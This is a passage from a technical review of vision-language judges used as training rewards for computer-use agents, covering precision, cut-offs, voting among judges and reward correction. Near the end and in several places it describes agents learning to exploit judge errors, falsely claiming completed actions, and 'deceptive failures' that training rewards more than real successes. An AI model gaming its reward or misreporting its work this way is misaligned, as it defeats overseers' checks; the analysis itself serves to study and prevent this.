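Precision was 99.0% in a sample. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining 1.0% reaches about 2.4%, so 1.0% is not an upper bound on wrong labels in the training data, although Shi and colleagues call it one.

The reported false negative rate of 5.2% is the share of rejected runs that had actually succeeded (25 of 480), not the share of successful runs that were rejected. The sample can't give recall directly, because it contains equal numbers of accepted and rejected runs, while the judge accepted about 53% of all runs on average. Reweighting the sample to match that rate gives a recall of about 96% and a false positive rate of about 1.2%.

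These error rates are much lower than those of most judges in other tests. GPT-5.4 itself accepted 13% of the failures in the *OSReward* test, where it saw only the last five screenshots and gave a plain verdict. The cut-off may explain some of the difference, but the runs and the evidence also differed. Command results in particular can show whether an edit reached the file. Shi and colleagues don't report precision and recall at other cut-offs, so we can't tell how a cut-off of 0.9 or 0.6 would have changed the error rates.

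The 99% precision also depends on the agent's success rate, which was about 55%. If the agent succeeded 10% of the time and the judge's error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 90%.

*ANCHOR* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) filtered runs without scoring them. It kept a run if the agent declared the task complete and Qwen3-VL-32B judged it successful. Annotators agreed with the verdict on 87 of 100 runs sampled after this filter, so its precision was about 87% (95% interval 79.0% to 92.2%). Wei and colleagues describe most of the disagreements as borderline. Their setup should have favoured high precision, because a model rewrote each task description after the run to match what the agent had done. The lower precision is probably due more to the weaker judge model than to the missing cut-off.

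Both teams used their judges to choose examples for imitation learning, and Shi and colleagues name reinforcement learning as the next step. Their fine-tuned agent improved from 24.6% to 40.2% on 244 OSWorld tasks scored by scripts, but they did not train an agent on data selected with a different threshold.

### A cut-off on the probability of "success"

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If a judge gives "success" 60% and "failure" 40%, it will usually answer "success", but a team that requires 90% would reject the run. Changing this threshold allows finer adjustments than changing the prompt, and the team can try every threshold on verdicts the judge has already produced. The team needs access to the probabilities, which open models provide but some commercial services don't.

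The probability of the judge's verdict may also be a poor measure of how uncertain the judge is. When a judge writes out its reasoning first, the verdict mostly repeats the conclusion of that reasoning, so its probability can be close to 100% even when the reasoning is wrong.

*Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares this kind of confidence with confidence that the model states in words. It studies an agent's clicks, where the probabilities depend partly on how the model splits screen coordinates into tokens. The paper therefore trains the agent to state its confidence, with one reward for clicking in the right place and another for stating a confidence that matches a target based on the click's position within the element. A one-word verdict contains no coordinates, so probabilities may work better for judges than for clicks.

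### What a score means

A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of success, so that about 80% of runs scored 0.8 succeed. Judges' raw scores often aren't calibrated. Sun and colleagues asked judges to rate successful runs for efficiency and for alignment, meaning how well the actions served the user's intent. They conclude that the ratings are miscalibrated, and that judges are better at ranking runs on these qualities than at scoring them.

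Their figures support this only weakly. GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% on ranking and 63.5% on whether the ratings themselves were right, but the two measures have different baselines. A judge that gave every run the same rating would get 50% for ranking, 50% for two-level alignment ratings and 33% for three-level efficiency ratings. Judges gave nearly every run the top rating for alignment, which is better evidence of miscalibration. These results also concern the quality of successful runs, so they provide little evidence of how well the judges score success itself.

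Calibration changes the scores but not their order, so it doesn't improve the curve of R against F. A team can use it to estimate the precision near a given cut-off, but the estimate holds only for the success rate in the calibration sample. Both precision and the share of successes at a given score fall when the agent's success rate falls, so a weaker agent needs a higher cut-off for the same precision.

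### Which successes a strict judge loses

Sun and colleagues sort wrongly rejected successes into three types. In some, the judge penalised the agent for reaching the goal by an unexpected route. In others, the judge counted detours or redundant steps as failure. In the rest, the final screen didn't confirm the result.

GPT-5.2, the strictest of the 27 judges by false positive rate, rejected successes much more often in the hard set, where some reached the goal by convoluted paths. It accepted only 30% of the successes in that set, compared with about 83% of the rest and 73% overall. The hard set contains about a fifth of all successes but about half of those GPT-5.2 rejected.

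Strictness didn't bring high precision on those runs either. On the hard set, GPT-5.2 accepted about 26 successes and 45 failures, a precision of 37%, compared with about 50% for Claude Opus 4.8. A judge that rejects ordinary failures can still accept deceptive ones.

A prompt can keep a judge from rejecting some successful runs. Sun and colleagues used one under which mistakes, retries and loops don't make a run a failure if the agent eventually reaches the right result. The SEAgent prompt has the judge look for redundant steps and the first error, and the Youtu-Agent Team found that this made judges more likely to reject successes over minor imperfections. Runs in which an agent recovers from a mistake can be valuable training examples. Wei and colleagues drop the mistaken steps from their data but keep the corrections, so that the agent can learn to recover.

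A prompt can't help when the evidence is missing, as with the compressed image whose file size never appeared on the screen. A strict judge will tend to reject such a run and a lenient one to accept it, whether or not the agent succeeded. Shi and colleagues address a version of this problem in which some programs don't refresh their windows after a command changes a file. Their prompt tells the judge to trust command results about file contents even if the screenshot looks out of date.

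*ProRe* (2025) collects new evidence by having one model plan checks of the device's state and other agents carry them out, so the reward doesn't rely only on the screens the original agent visited. This can reduce both false positives and false negatives, which changing the threshold can't do.

### The cost of collecting more runs

Each run yields an accepted success with probability pR, so the agent needs 1/(pR) runs on average for each one.

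| Agent's success rate | Recall 90% | Recall 70% | Recall 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 37 runs | 48 runs | 67 runs |
| 10% | 11 runs | 14 runs | 20 runs |
| 50% | 2.2 runs | 2.9 runs | 4 runs |

Cutting recall from 90% to 50% multiplies the number of runs by 1.8 at every success rate. Switching GLM-4.5V to the stricter prompt would increase the number of runs by only about 20%.

Shi and colleagues estimate that collecting their data takes about 10,000 runs of about five minutes each, or a little over a day on a 128-core server with 32 runs in parallel. The model that generated the data cost about $0.26 per run. If a stricter cut-off halved recall, collecting the same number of accepted successes would take another day and about $2,600 more. That seems modest for cleaner imitation data, and it supports the Youtu-Agent Team's view that more sampling can make up for lost recall, whereas unreliable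 rewards damage training directly.

Low recall does more harm in reinforcement learning with a fixed number of attempts per task. Suppose an agent solves a task 3% of the time and makes 64 attempts. A judge with 90% recall would recognise at least one success in about 83% of these 64-attempt groups, and a judge with 50% recall in about 62%. With four attempts on a task that the agent solves 10% of the time, these figures fall to 31% and 19%. With the lower-recall judge, the team would have to add attempts or repeat tasks to make up the difference.

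More sampling also can't recover a kind of success that the judge almost always rejects. If the judge rejects every solution that uses shell commands, ten times as many runs will produce ten times as many accepted solutions that use menus, but still none that use the shell. The Youtu-Agent Team lists as an open question whether its own voting method systematically discards valuable examples, and the same concern applies to any strict judge.

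### Choosing a cut-off from labeled runs

Teams can choose a cut-off from a sample of human-labeled runs. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, give a procedure that comes with a statistical guarantee. They developed it for stopping language model agents that are heading for failure, and it limits the share of successful runs that a monitor stops by mistake. They note that users can swap the roles of success and failure. For a reward, the swapped version limits the false positive rate:

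1. Collect runs from the agent that will be trained, have people label them, and set aside the failures.
2. Have the judge score each failure, and sort the scores.
3. Decide on the highest acceptable false positive rate, such as 5%, and the confidence required, such as 95%.
4. Take as the cut-off the lowest of these scores for which a binomial calculation gives that confidence, and accept only runs that score above it.

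With these settings, the procedure needs at least 59 labeled failures, because if the true false positive rate were 5%, there would be slightly less than a 5% chance that none of 59 failures scored above the cut-off. With exactly 59, the cut-off has to be the highest failure score, which could lower recall a lot. With 181, four failures may score above the cut-off.

If any of the 59 failures scores 1.0, no run can score above the cut-off, and the judge would accept nothing. This is more likely when scores come in steps of 0.1, because many runs share the same value. If it happens, the team needs more labels, finer scores or a better judge.

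A limit on the false-positive rate F doesn't guarantee high precision when the agent is weak. For 90% precision with a 10% success rate and 50% recall, F must be about 0.6% or less. Showing that with 95% confidence would take at least 484 labeled failures, none of them scoring above the cut-off.

It is usually easier to check precision directly by labeling a random sample of accepted runs, which doesn't require an estimate of the agent's success rate. If people confirm every run in a sample of 59, the team can claim with 95% confidence that precision is at least 95%. To claim at least 99% with the same confidence, they need to confirm every run in a sample of 299. Estimating a precision of around 90% to within five percentage points takes about 140 labels, and to within three points about 385.

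The sample for this check should be separate from the one used to choose the cut-off. A team that tries many prompts and cut-offs on the same labels and keeps the best combination will overestimate that combination's precision, because part of its apparent advantage is luck. Similarly, Sadhuka and colleagues use one set of runs to build their score and another to set its cut-off.

Their guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the labeled ones. Training changes the agent's runs, so a cut-off chosen before training can stop meeting its target. The team would need to label fresh accepted runs from time to time, and a few dozen each time would be enough to notice a large fall in precision.

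## Does voting among several judges remove false positives?

Without changing the prompt or the cut-off, a team can also collect several verdicts on each run and combine them. If the verdicts were independent, this would remove most false positives and lower recall moderately. Published tests show a much smaller gain, because verdicts on the same run tend to be wrong together. Some majority votes accept more failed runs than the best single judge in the vote.

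### Independent votes

Suppose each vote has recall R and false positive rate F, and the votes on a run are independent. The unanimity rule accepts a run only if every vote says success, so with n votes its recall is Rⁿ and its false positive rate is Fⁿ. A majority of three needs at least two success votes. If a single vote accepts a run with probability a, the majority accepts it with probability

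3a² − 2a³

The table applies these rules to a lenient judge with R = 90% and F = 30%, close to the rates of GLM-4.5V with the *ZeroGUI* prompt. The last column gives precision for an agent that succeeds in 10% of its runs.

| Rule | R | F | R − F | Precision at p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote | 90% | 30% | 0.60 | 25% |
| Majority of three | 97% | 22% | 0.76 | 33% |
| Majority of five | 99% | 16% | 0.83 | 40% |
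| Unanimity of two | 81% | 9% | 0.72 | 50% |
| Unanimity of three | 73% | 2.7% | 0.70 | 75% |
| Unanimity of four | 66% | 0.8% | 0.65 | 90% |

Under the unanimity rule, each extra vote multiplies the odds that an accepted run is a real success by R / F, which is 3 here. The odds are 1:9 before any vote and 9:1 after four. Majority voting raises R and lowers F, so it gives the largest R − F, but it leaves far more false positives than unanimity. For this weak agent, unanimity works better with GRPO's group comparison, where the expected gap in advantage between a success and a failure is about 1.3 with one vote, 1.9 with a majority of five and 2.5 with unanimity of four.

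A team that requires four unanimous "success" votes can also stop at the first "failure", because no later vote can change the outcome. In this example, a run would need about 1.6 votes on average instead of four, and about 2.1 even if all four votes on a run always matched.

### Why a majority can accept more failures

If judges vote independently, taking the majority moves the probability of accepting a failure further from 50%. If each judge accepts a certain kind of failure 30% of the time, a majority of three accepts it 22% of the time. If each judge accepts it 70% of the time, a majority of three accepts it 78% of the time, and a majority of five 84%. Requiring that four judges all accept the failure would cut the 70% to 24%.

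In the hard set of *OSReward*, 17 of the 27 judges accepted more than half of the failures, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 69%. Taking a majority vote over repeated judgments from one of these judges would probably leave its false positive rate unchanged or raise it.

A judge's average F therefore isn't enough to predict what voting will do. A judge with the same 30% average might accept a deceptive quarter of the failures 90% of the time and the other three-quarters 10% of the time. Voting then works well on the ordinary failures and hardly at all on the deceptive ones. The false positive rate is 26% for a majority of three. For unanimity of four it is 16%, about 20 times the 0.8% in the table. Precision at a 10% success rate rises from 25% to no more than 31%, however many votes the team adds, because the judge accepts deceptive failures as often as successes.

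If a run passes only when all n votes accept it, the false positive rate is the average of aⁿ over the failed runs, where a is the probability that one vote accepts a given run. This is at least as large as the single-vote false positive rate raised to the power n, and the two are equal only if every failed run is equally likely to be accepted.

### Asking the same judge again

Sun and colleagues sampled each judge five times on the same input, and 6% to 9% of verdicts changed. The judges' overall accuracy stayed about the same, so the changes must have corrected about as many errors as they introduced.

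GPT-5.5 had the steadiest verdicts, so a second query would presumably change about 6% of them, correcting errors on about 3% of runs and introducing errors on another 3%. Since GPT-5.5 was wrong on 10.5% of the runs, a second query would correct roughly three in ten of its errors and repeat the rest. If the errors on the two queries were independent, it would correct nearly nine in ten.

In *ZeroGUI*, voting lowered the judge's recall from 61.7% to 51.1%, whereas four independent votes would have lowered it to about 14%. The votes mostly agreed with one another, which preserved recall but also many of the false positives.

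Varying the screenshots adds little to a vote. When Sun and colleagues showed a judge the last three screenshots instead of five, or the first and the last two, 5% to 7% of its verdicts changed, no more than when they asked the same question twice. Removing the agent's text changed far more verdicts but made the judges less accurate, so it is a poor way to get a second verdict.

### Asking different judges

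Judges from different companies agreed with each other almost as much as judges from the same model family. Sun and colleagues compared the verdicts of all 27 judges in pairs using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge accepts. Kappa was about 0.71 among the strongest judges. It averaged 0.73 within a model family and 0.71 across families.

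Some of that agreement is harmless, because two good judges usually agree by both being right. Two judges with the error rates of Claude Opus 4.8 and independent errors would have a kappa of about 0.63. At a kappa of 0.71, they agree on about 86% of the runs and are both wrong on about 3%, compared with about 1% if their errors were independent.

A majority vote of the top three judges was about one point more accurate than the best single judge, but cost several times as much. If the three judges' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right on about 97% of the runs instead of about 91%. Even with a kappa of 0.71, voting could gain more than one point, so the best three judges probably share more of their errors than an average pair does.

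Sun and colleagues also report that, on 99% of the runs, at least one judge in their pool was right. They take this to mean that the correct verdict is almost always available and that voting doesn't identify which judge to trust. The figure is less encouraging than it sounds, because a judge that accepts everything paired with one that rejects everything would always include the correct verdict and carry no information. Two of the judges in this test come close to this pair. GPT-5.2 recognised 92% of the failures and Qwen3-VL-30B recognised 99.8% of the successes, so at least one of the two was right on at least 95% of the runs.

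They recommend replacing hard votes with confidence-weighted labels but leave testing this to future work. In a simple version, the reward would be the share of votes for success, so three out of four would earn 0.75. This reduces sampling noise, but the average reward of a failed run stays at F. A failed run that receives only success votes would still earn the full reward.

### Requiring agreement on failures too

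The Youtu-Agent Team designed a voting method for training rewards in *CUARewardBench* and called it Unanimous Prompt Ensemble. It has three voters, each a pairing of a model with a prompt:

- Qwen2.5-VL-32B with the stricter *SEAgent* prompt
- GLM-4.5V with the *SEAgent* prompt
- GLM-4.5V with the more lenient *ZeroGUI* prompt

A run is labeled a success or a failure only if all three judges agree on the verdict. Otherwise it gets no label, which is known as abstention. The team reasoned that a strict prompt makes "success" verdicts more reliable and a lenient prompt makes "failure" verdicts more reliable, so combining the prompts should improve both.

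The table shows the results as counts of the benchmark's 139 successes and 133 failures, which follow from the published rates.

| Method | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Failures rejected | No label | Precision | Precision at p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V, strict prompt, one query | 107 | 22 | 32 | 111 | 0 | 82.9% | 34% |
| Same judge and prompt, two queries that must agree | 91 | 17 | 22 | 102 | 40 | 84.3% | 36% |
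| Qwen and GLM, strict prompt, must agree | 82 | 9 | 18 | 96 | 67 | 90.1% | 49% |
| Three voters, majority | 120 | 27 | 19 | 106 | 0 | 81.6% | 32% |
| Three voters, must agree | 79 | 9 | 6 | 84 | 94 | 89.8% | 48% |

Majority voting among three judges mainly made the judging more lenient. Its recall was 86.3%, well above that of GLM-4.5V with the strict prompt, but it accepted five more failures. Requiring strict unanimity cut false positives from 27 to 9, but it lowered recall to 56.8% and left about 35% of the runs without a label.

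If the three voters' errors had been independent, they would have jointly accepted about one failure instead of nine. Asking GLM-4.5V twice with the same prompt removed about 5 of its 22 false positives but lost 16 successes, which is a poor tradeoff. Adding a different model removed 13 false positives and lost 25 successes.

The third voter, GLM-4.5V with the lenient prompt, removed no false positives, so a team that cares only about false positives could leave it out. The other two voters together accepted only nine failures, and the third accepted all nine as well. It did cut the number of successes labeled as failures from 18 to 6.

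In the published comparison of majority voting with strict unanimity, the two-voter "majority" counts a tie as a failure. It therefore accepts a run only if both voters do, so its precision and recall are identical to those of strict unanimity, at 90.1% and 59.0%. The two methods differ only on split runs. The majority version rejects them, which puts 57 successes among the rejected runs, while the strict version leaves them unlabeled and rejects 18 successes. The team concludes that majority voting raises precision but makes "failure" verdicts less reliable. That conclusion applies to this tie rule, not to majority voting in general. A real majority vote, with three voters, made "failure" verdicts more reliable and "success" verdicts slightly less reliable than those of the strict GLM-4.5V judge. The team also calls the vote in *ZeroGUI* a majority vote, although Yang and colleagues required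 all four verdicts to be "success".

The 89.8% precision is based on 88 accepted runs, so its 95% interval is about 82% to 95%. The team also chose the voters after studying the same 272 runs, which probably makes the figure somewhat too high.

### Where the voters' errors overlap

Results for individual applications show that how well voting removes false positives depends on how many errors the judges share. In LibreOffice Impress, a presentation program, GLM-4.5V with the strict prompt accepted 12 successes and 4 failures, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B accepted 12 successes and 2 failures. When both had to accept, they accepted 12 successes and no failures. Their false positives didn't overlap, so the result matched the formula for independent errors.

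On LibreOffice Writer tasks, GLM-4.5V accepted 9 successes and 4 failures, and Qwen accepted 7 successes and 4 failures. Requiring both to accept left 5 successes and 3 failures, so precision fell from 69% for GLM-4.5V alone to 63%. Adding the third voter lowered precision to 57%, and the three-judge vote discarded more than half of GLM-4.5V's correct acceptances while removing only one false positive. Writer tasks often depend on small formatting details, such as whether a strike-through reaches the end of the line, and both models may miss the same ones. The counts are small, but they suggest that a team should check a voting rule separately for each kind of task.

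The team ran a similar experiment on single steps, in which the judges labeled one action as helpful or harmful. Qwen and GLM-4.5V, both with the strict prompt, received the whole run. The third voter received only the screenshots up to that step, the code of the action, and a red circle where the agent had clicked. Adding it removed about 11 of the roughly 31 false positives, close to the 14 expected if the judges' errors were independent, and lost only about 7 correct acceptances. In the run-level test, the third voter received the same screenshots as the other voters but a different prompt, and it removed no false positives. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that a voter with different evidence is more useful than one with a different prompt.

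Step verdicts were also much harder to agree on. The three voters left about 55% of the steps unlabeled.

### What happens to runs without a label

Abstention does not change which runs the judge accepts. When all three voters must vote success, the judge accepts the same 88 runs whether split runs count as failures or get no label. Abstention does change which runs are penalized. If the split runs had counted as failures, the training data would have contained 60 successes labeled as failures instead of 6.

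Whether abstaining on split votes is worth the lost data depends on the agent's success rate. On the benchmark, the voters split on 39% of the successes and 30% of the failures. At those rates, if an agent succeeds 10% of the time, about 310 of every 1,000 runs would be split, and 87% of those would be failures. Compared with counting split runs as failures, abstention would discard about 270 correct penalties to avoid 39 wrong ones. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time, about 370 runs would be split and 84% of them would be successes, so counting them as failures would mostly penalize successes. Abstention therefore seems more useful late in training, when false negatives are the larger problem.

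Voting is more accurate than a single query on the runs it labels. The voters accept 93% of the labeled successes and 10% of the labeled failures, while a single query to GLM-4.5V with the strict prompt accepts 77% and 17%. Precision for the weak agent is still only 48%.

Missing labels do the most harm when groups are small. If an agent makes four attempts per task and succeeds half the time, and verdicts within a group are independent, the single strict judge would give at least one success and one failure in about 87% of groups. If three voters must agree, about 61% of groups would contain both, and the agent would learn nothing about success from the rest. With 64 attempts per task, the loss would hardly matter.

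Requiring a unanimous vote also rejects successful runs unevenly across applications. All three voters accepted 12 of the 16 successes in Chrome, but only 6 of the 17 in LibreOffice Calc and 4 of the 12 in Writer. Chrome supplied about 12% of the successful runs and about 15% of the accepted ones, while Writer's share fell from about 9% to 5%. An agent trained on these labels would practise browser tasks more than their share of the original task list, and would see fewer correct examples of tasks that are hard for its judges to check.

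A similar effect could occur within one application. Judges have most trouble with runs that stop just short of the goal and successes that take an odd route, so discarding runs on which the voters disagree should remove many of both. The agent would then get neither a reward nor a penalty for stopping early, and would learn mostly from runs that clearly worked or clearly didn't. Collecting extra attempts in applications where the voters often disagree could offset the shift between applications, but not the shift within them.

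The team has not tested the method in reinforcement learning, so it doesn't know whether the benchmark results would hold on the runs an agent produces in training, or how the method would behave as the agent changes.

### Agreement filters for collected data

A team building a data set can justify abstention more easily because it can discard doubtful runs and still have plenty left. Sun and colleagues did this for *OS-Shepherd-100K*, a collection of judged runs for training new judges. They had concluded that voting can't make verdicts more accurate when judges make the same mistakes, so they used the votes to decide which runs to keep.

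The collection started from 321,631 verdicts on runs from the web, Windows, macOS, Ubuntu and Android. Only strong judges voted, and the team varied both the judge and the number of screenshots it saw. The team kept a run if the votes were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges dissented. About 85% of the runs passed, leaving about 70,000 for the main training stage. These figures imply roughly four verdicts per run.

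Few runs were lost compared with the 35% that the Unanimous Prompt Ensemble left unlabeled. Stronger judges agree more often, and requiring a nearly unanimous vote is less strict than requiring a unanimous one. The runs may also have been easier.

Sun and colleagues say that the retained labels are reliable in practice, and judges fine-tuned on them did become more accurate against human labels. As a rough estimate from their benchmark's agreement figures, two judges with a kappa of 0.71 and the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.8 would agree on about 86% of runs. About one in thirty of the agreed labels would be wrong, compared with one in ten for a single judge. Voting doesn't remove the errors that all the judges share, so a failed run that every judge marks as a success still passes the filter with a "success" label.

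The filter's effect on the mix of tasks is hard to separate from the team's other choices. Mobile runs fell from 10% of the verdicts to 5.4% of the final samples, while web runs rose from 37% to 44%. Disagreement among judges probably didn't cause the drop in mobile runs, since judges were most accurate on mobile in the benchmark's hard set. The team also balanced the data by platform and outcome, and the number of verdicts per run may have differed between sources.

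### Judges that see different things

Other developers try to make the votes less alike by giving each judge a different job. *Mobile-Agent-v3* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that filtered training runs for the GUI-Owl agents. One critic examines the screens before and after each action and marks the action good, neutral or harmful. Another assesses the whole run using a language model that reasons over text and a multimodal model that receives both text and images. A consensus mechanism combines the results into a final judgment.

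The step critic is more likely to catch an action that had no effect, because it looks directly at what changed on the screen. The two run-level channels probably share more errors, because both read text. *OSReward* found that judges rely heavily on text even when they also see screenshots. If the agent confidently describes something it never did, both channels could accept the claim.

The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* describes a consensus among three systems, one of which doesn't depend on the screen. System A reads the phone's own data, such as operating system interfaces, database logs, network traffic and files, to check whether a download finished or a setting changed. System B breaks the task into milestones and checks whether the run reached each one. System C searches the sequence of actions and observations for detours or apparent progress that never reaches the goal.

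The voting rule gives System A more weight than the others:

1. If System A can read the final state and finds a failure, the run fails, whatever B and C say.
2. If System A finds a success, the run succeeds unless both B and C object, in which case a person decides.
3. If System A can't read the final state, B and C must agree. A person decides if they don't.

Before the vote, any one of the three can also fail a run for a safety violation, such as an unauthorised payment.

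System A can catch failures that leave no trace on the screen, and its errors should be largely independent of a vision-language model's. But it only covers tasks whose result can be checked in the phone's data. On the rest, the decision depends on B and C, and a failed run passes if both accept it. Under the first rule, B and C also can't overturn System A if it rejects a real success, as other scripted checkers can. A repair module then treats the run as a failure that needs correcting.

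Having humans judge the runs on which the systems disagree solves much of the problem with abstention, because the difficult tasks stay in the data. The developers also use the human decisions to adjust the prompts and thresholds of the three systems, and they report that the systems agree more often with each round. Higher agreement is an improvement only if the systems are also right more often, and adjusting all three on the same cases could instead make their errors more alike.

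This consensus selects runs for supervised training, where the agent imitates good examples. For reinforcement learning, the developers query a single judge several times and base the reward on the majority verdict. These votes are the least independent kind because they all come from the same judge. Voting evens out verdicts that vary from one query to the next, but a failed run that the judge usually accepts will usually still pass. The developers introduced repeated judging together with stricter conditions, so the gain they measured doesn't show how much the voting contributed.

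## Can the reward be corrected, or the judge retrained, to offset its errors?

Stricter prompts, cut-offs and votes change which runs the judge accepts. A team can also keep the judge's verdicts and use its measured error rates to adjust the reward for each one. Sumyk and Kosovan did this and reported better agents on three desktop benchmarks. However, their correction changes the learning update less than it appears to, and it can't offset errors that an agent learns to exploit. Retraining the judge might offset those errors. Sun and colleagues have released two judges that they trained to accept fewer failed runs.

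### How the correction works

If errors depend only on whether a run succeeded, successful runs earn an average reward of R and failed runs an average of F. The correction shifts and stretches the verdict so that these averages become 1 and 0. With v for the verdict (1 for success, 0 for failure):

corrected reward = (v − F) / (R − F)

If a judge has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, R − F is 0.8. The corrected reward is (1 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 1.125 for an accepted run and (0 − 0.1) / 0.8 = −0.125 for a rejected run. The judge accepts 90% of successes, so their average reward is 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1. It accepts 10% of failures, so their average reward is 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0. These averages match those of a perfect judge, although no single run receives exactly 1 or 0.

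The idea comes from Jingkang Wang, Yang Liu and Bo Li's *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2020). They describe the noise with a table giving the probability that each true reward turns into each observed one, and use the table to recover the true reward on average. Cai and colleagues note that this earlier work dealt with control tasks and Q-learning, in which an agent learns the value of each action. They apply the same formula to language models under the name "backward correction", and Sumyk and Kosovan apply it to GUI agents. The correction works only if R is larger than F.

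The formula also turns a judge's acceptance rate into an estimate of the agent's success rate. If the judge above accepts 18% of runs, the estimate is (0.18 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 10%. A team that treated the acceptance rate as the success rate would think the agent succeeds almost twice as often as it does.

Estimating R and F requires runs whose true outcomes are known. Sumyk and Kosovan wrote 7,560 tasks, 60 for each of 42 applications on each of macOS, Windows and Linux. They trained the agent on two-thirds of these tasks and on instructions from three existing datasets. They used the remaining 840 tasks per operating system, which had ground-truth labels, only to measure the judge's errors.

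### What the experiment found

The agent was UI-TARS, and the judge was Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model that saw only the last screenshot of each run. The team trained the agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses a reward predicted by a second network, the critic, instead of the group average. They trained one agent for each operating system and one unified agent for all three, with separate versions of each for raw and corrected rewards. The table gives success rates in percent on a benchmark for each system.

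| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 33.1 | 28.3 |
| Unified agent, raw reward | 12.9 | 38.3 | 38.5 |
| Unified agent, corrected reward | 14.4 | 40.3 | 39.9 |
| One agent per system, raw reward | 14.9 | 35.7 | 41.8 |
| One agent per system, corrected reward | 20.3 | 44.2 | 43.2 |

With one agent per system, raw rewards raised success by 7.5 points on average and the correction added another 5.1. For the unified agent, the correction added only 1.6 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on the judge's uncorrected verdicts.

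The paper's conclusion says that raw rewards slightly reduced performance on OSWorld, but its results show an increase from 28.3% to 41.8%, the largest gain from raw rewards on any of the three benchmarks. The correction helped least on OSWorld.

The paper reports no repeated training runs or measure of spread. All fifteen rates correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 202 on macOSWorld, 154 on Windows Agent Arena and 361 on OSWorld, which suggests that each agent attempted each task once. If so, the correction raised the per-system agents' totals by 11 tasks on macOSWorld, 13 on Windows Agent Arena and 5 on OSWorld, and the unified agent's totals by 3, 3 and 5.

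If the attempts were independent, the difference between two agents would have a standard error of about 3.8 points on macOSWorld and 5.6 on Windows Agent Arena, so the two largest gains are each about one and a half standard errors. These standard errors are somewhat too large because both agents attempted the same tasks, but they also leave out the variation between training runs. The corrected agent did better in all six comparisons, which is some evidence of a real effect, but the three unified comparisons come from a single pair of trained agents, so there are only four separate pairs. If the correction had no effect, the corrected agent would still do better in all four about one time in 16.

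### Why the correction should change little

Like the raw reward, the corrected reward takes only two values, one for accepted runs and one for rejected runs. *ZeroGUI* (Yang et al.) normalises rewards within each group, which removes the difference between raw and corrected rewards. When the judge accepts 16 of 64 runs, each accepted run has an advantage of +1.73 with raw rewards. With corrected rewards of 1.125 and −0.125, the average is about 0.19 and the standard deviation about 0.54, so the advantage is again +1.73. The update is the same for any R and F, as long as R is larger than F.

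Cai and colleagues point this out, and to avoid it they pass their corrected rewards directly into the update, without group normalisation. In their mathematics experiments, the corrected training did better than ordinary GRPO with noisy rewards. The comparison seems to change both the reward and the normalisation, so part of the gain could come from removing the very large weights that normalisation gives to a rare verdict.

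Cai and colleagues also propose a "forward correction", which needs only the judge's recall, R. It gives an accepted run the weight 1 − R and a rejected run the weight −R, so with a recall of 90% the weights are +0.1 and −0.9. On average, a success then has no effect on the update, and a failure pushes the agent away from what it did. They found this version more stable when the noise was heavy. But its weights are the raw verdict (1 or 0) minus R, and subtracting any other constant would give the same expected update. The constant affects only how much the update varies from batch to batch.

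PPO doesn't normalise within a group of runs on the same task, but it should behave similarly. If every reward shifts by the same amount, the critic learns to predict the shifted reward, so the difference between reward and prediction stays the same. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that shifting and rescaling the reward doesn't affect the policy gradient in expectation, and that the practical effect may depend on normalisation and training settings. They don't report those settings, so we can only speculate about which of them might explain the gain.

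Their training objective multiplies the final reward by a discount factor for every step, so the same reward is worth less after a longer run. The shift therefore varies with run length, and the argument above no longer holds. With raw rewards, a failed run earns F on average before discounting, and discounting reduces this less if the run ends early.

Suppose the judge has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%, and the discount factor is 0.99, a common default. The agent can give up after five steps and always fail, or work for 50 steps and succeed 10% of the time. The judge accepts 30% of the five-step runs and 36% of the 50-step runs.

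| | Raw reward | Raw reward, discounted | Corrected reward, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up after 5 steps | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Work for 50 steps | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

In this example, the agent trained on the discounted raw reward learns to give up, because giving up is more rewarding at any discount factor below about 0.996. With the corrected reward, it learns to work, since failures earn nothing on average, whatever their length. When errors are random, the correction changes the direction of the expected update only through this effect of discounting. A team could test this by training an agent on raw rewards without discounting. If that agent did as well as the corrected one, the discount would explain the gain, and teams that don't discount would have no reason to expect it.

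Early in training, the critic may predict roughly zero for every run. Raw rewards then make the actions in accepted runs more likely and have little effect on those in rejected runs, while corrected rewards also make the actions in rejected runs less likely. For the judge in the table, with 10% of runs succeeding, the correction would make early updates about a third less noisy. This benefit should fade as the critic learns.

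**Reward scale.** Dividing by R − F scales this judge's rewards up by a factor of 1.67. If the implementation doesn't rescale advantages, this has much the same effect as a larger learning rate, which could help or harm depending on whether the original rate was too low. In setups that penalise the agent for moving away from the original model, the larger reward would also offset the weakening that El Mansouri and colleagues describe, but Sumyk and Kosovan's objective has no such penalty.

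Differences in the judge's error rates between operating systems probably don't explain the gain from correction. When one agent trains on three systems, the judge has a different R and F on each, so the raw rewards give more weight to systems on which the judge is more accurate. Correcting each system with its own rates would even this out. If this explained the gain, the unified agent should have gained the most, but the gain was about three times larger for the separate agents.

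### Errors that no fixed correction can repair

A correction based on overall error rates gives every accepted run the same reward. The judge in the earlier example accepts 80% of successes, 90% of deceptive failures and no obvious failures. Its false positive rate is 22.5% at the start of training, so the corrected reward is 1.35 for an accepted run and −0.39 for a rejected one. The average reward is then 1.00 for a success, 1.17 for a deceptive failure and −0.39 for an obvious failure. Training still favours deceptive failures over real successes because the judge accepts them more often.

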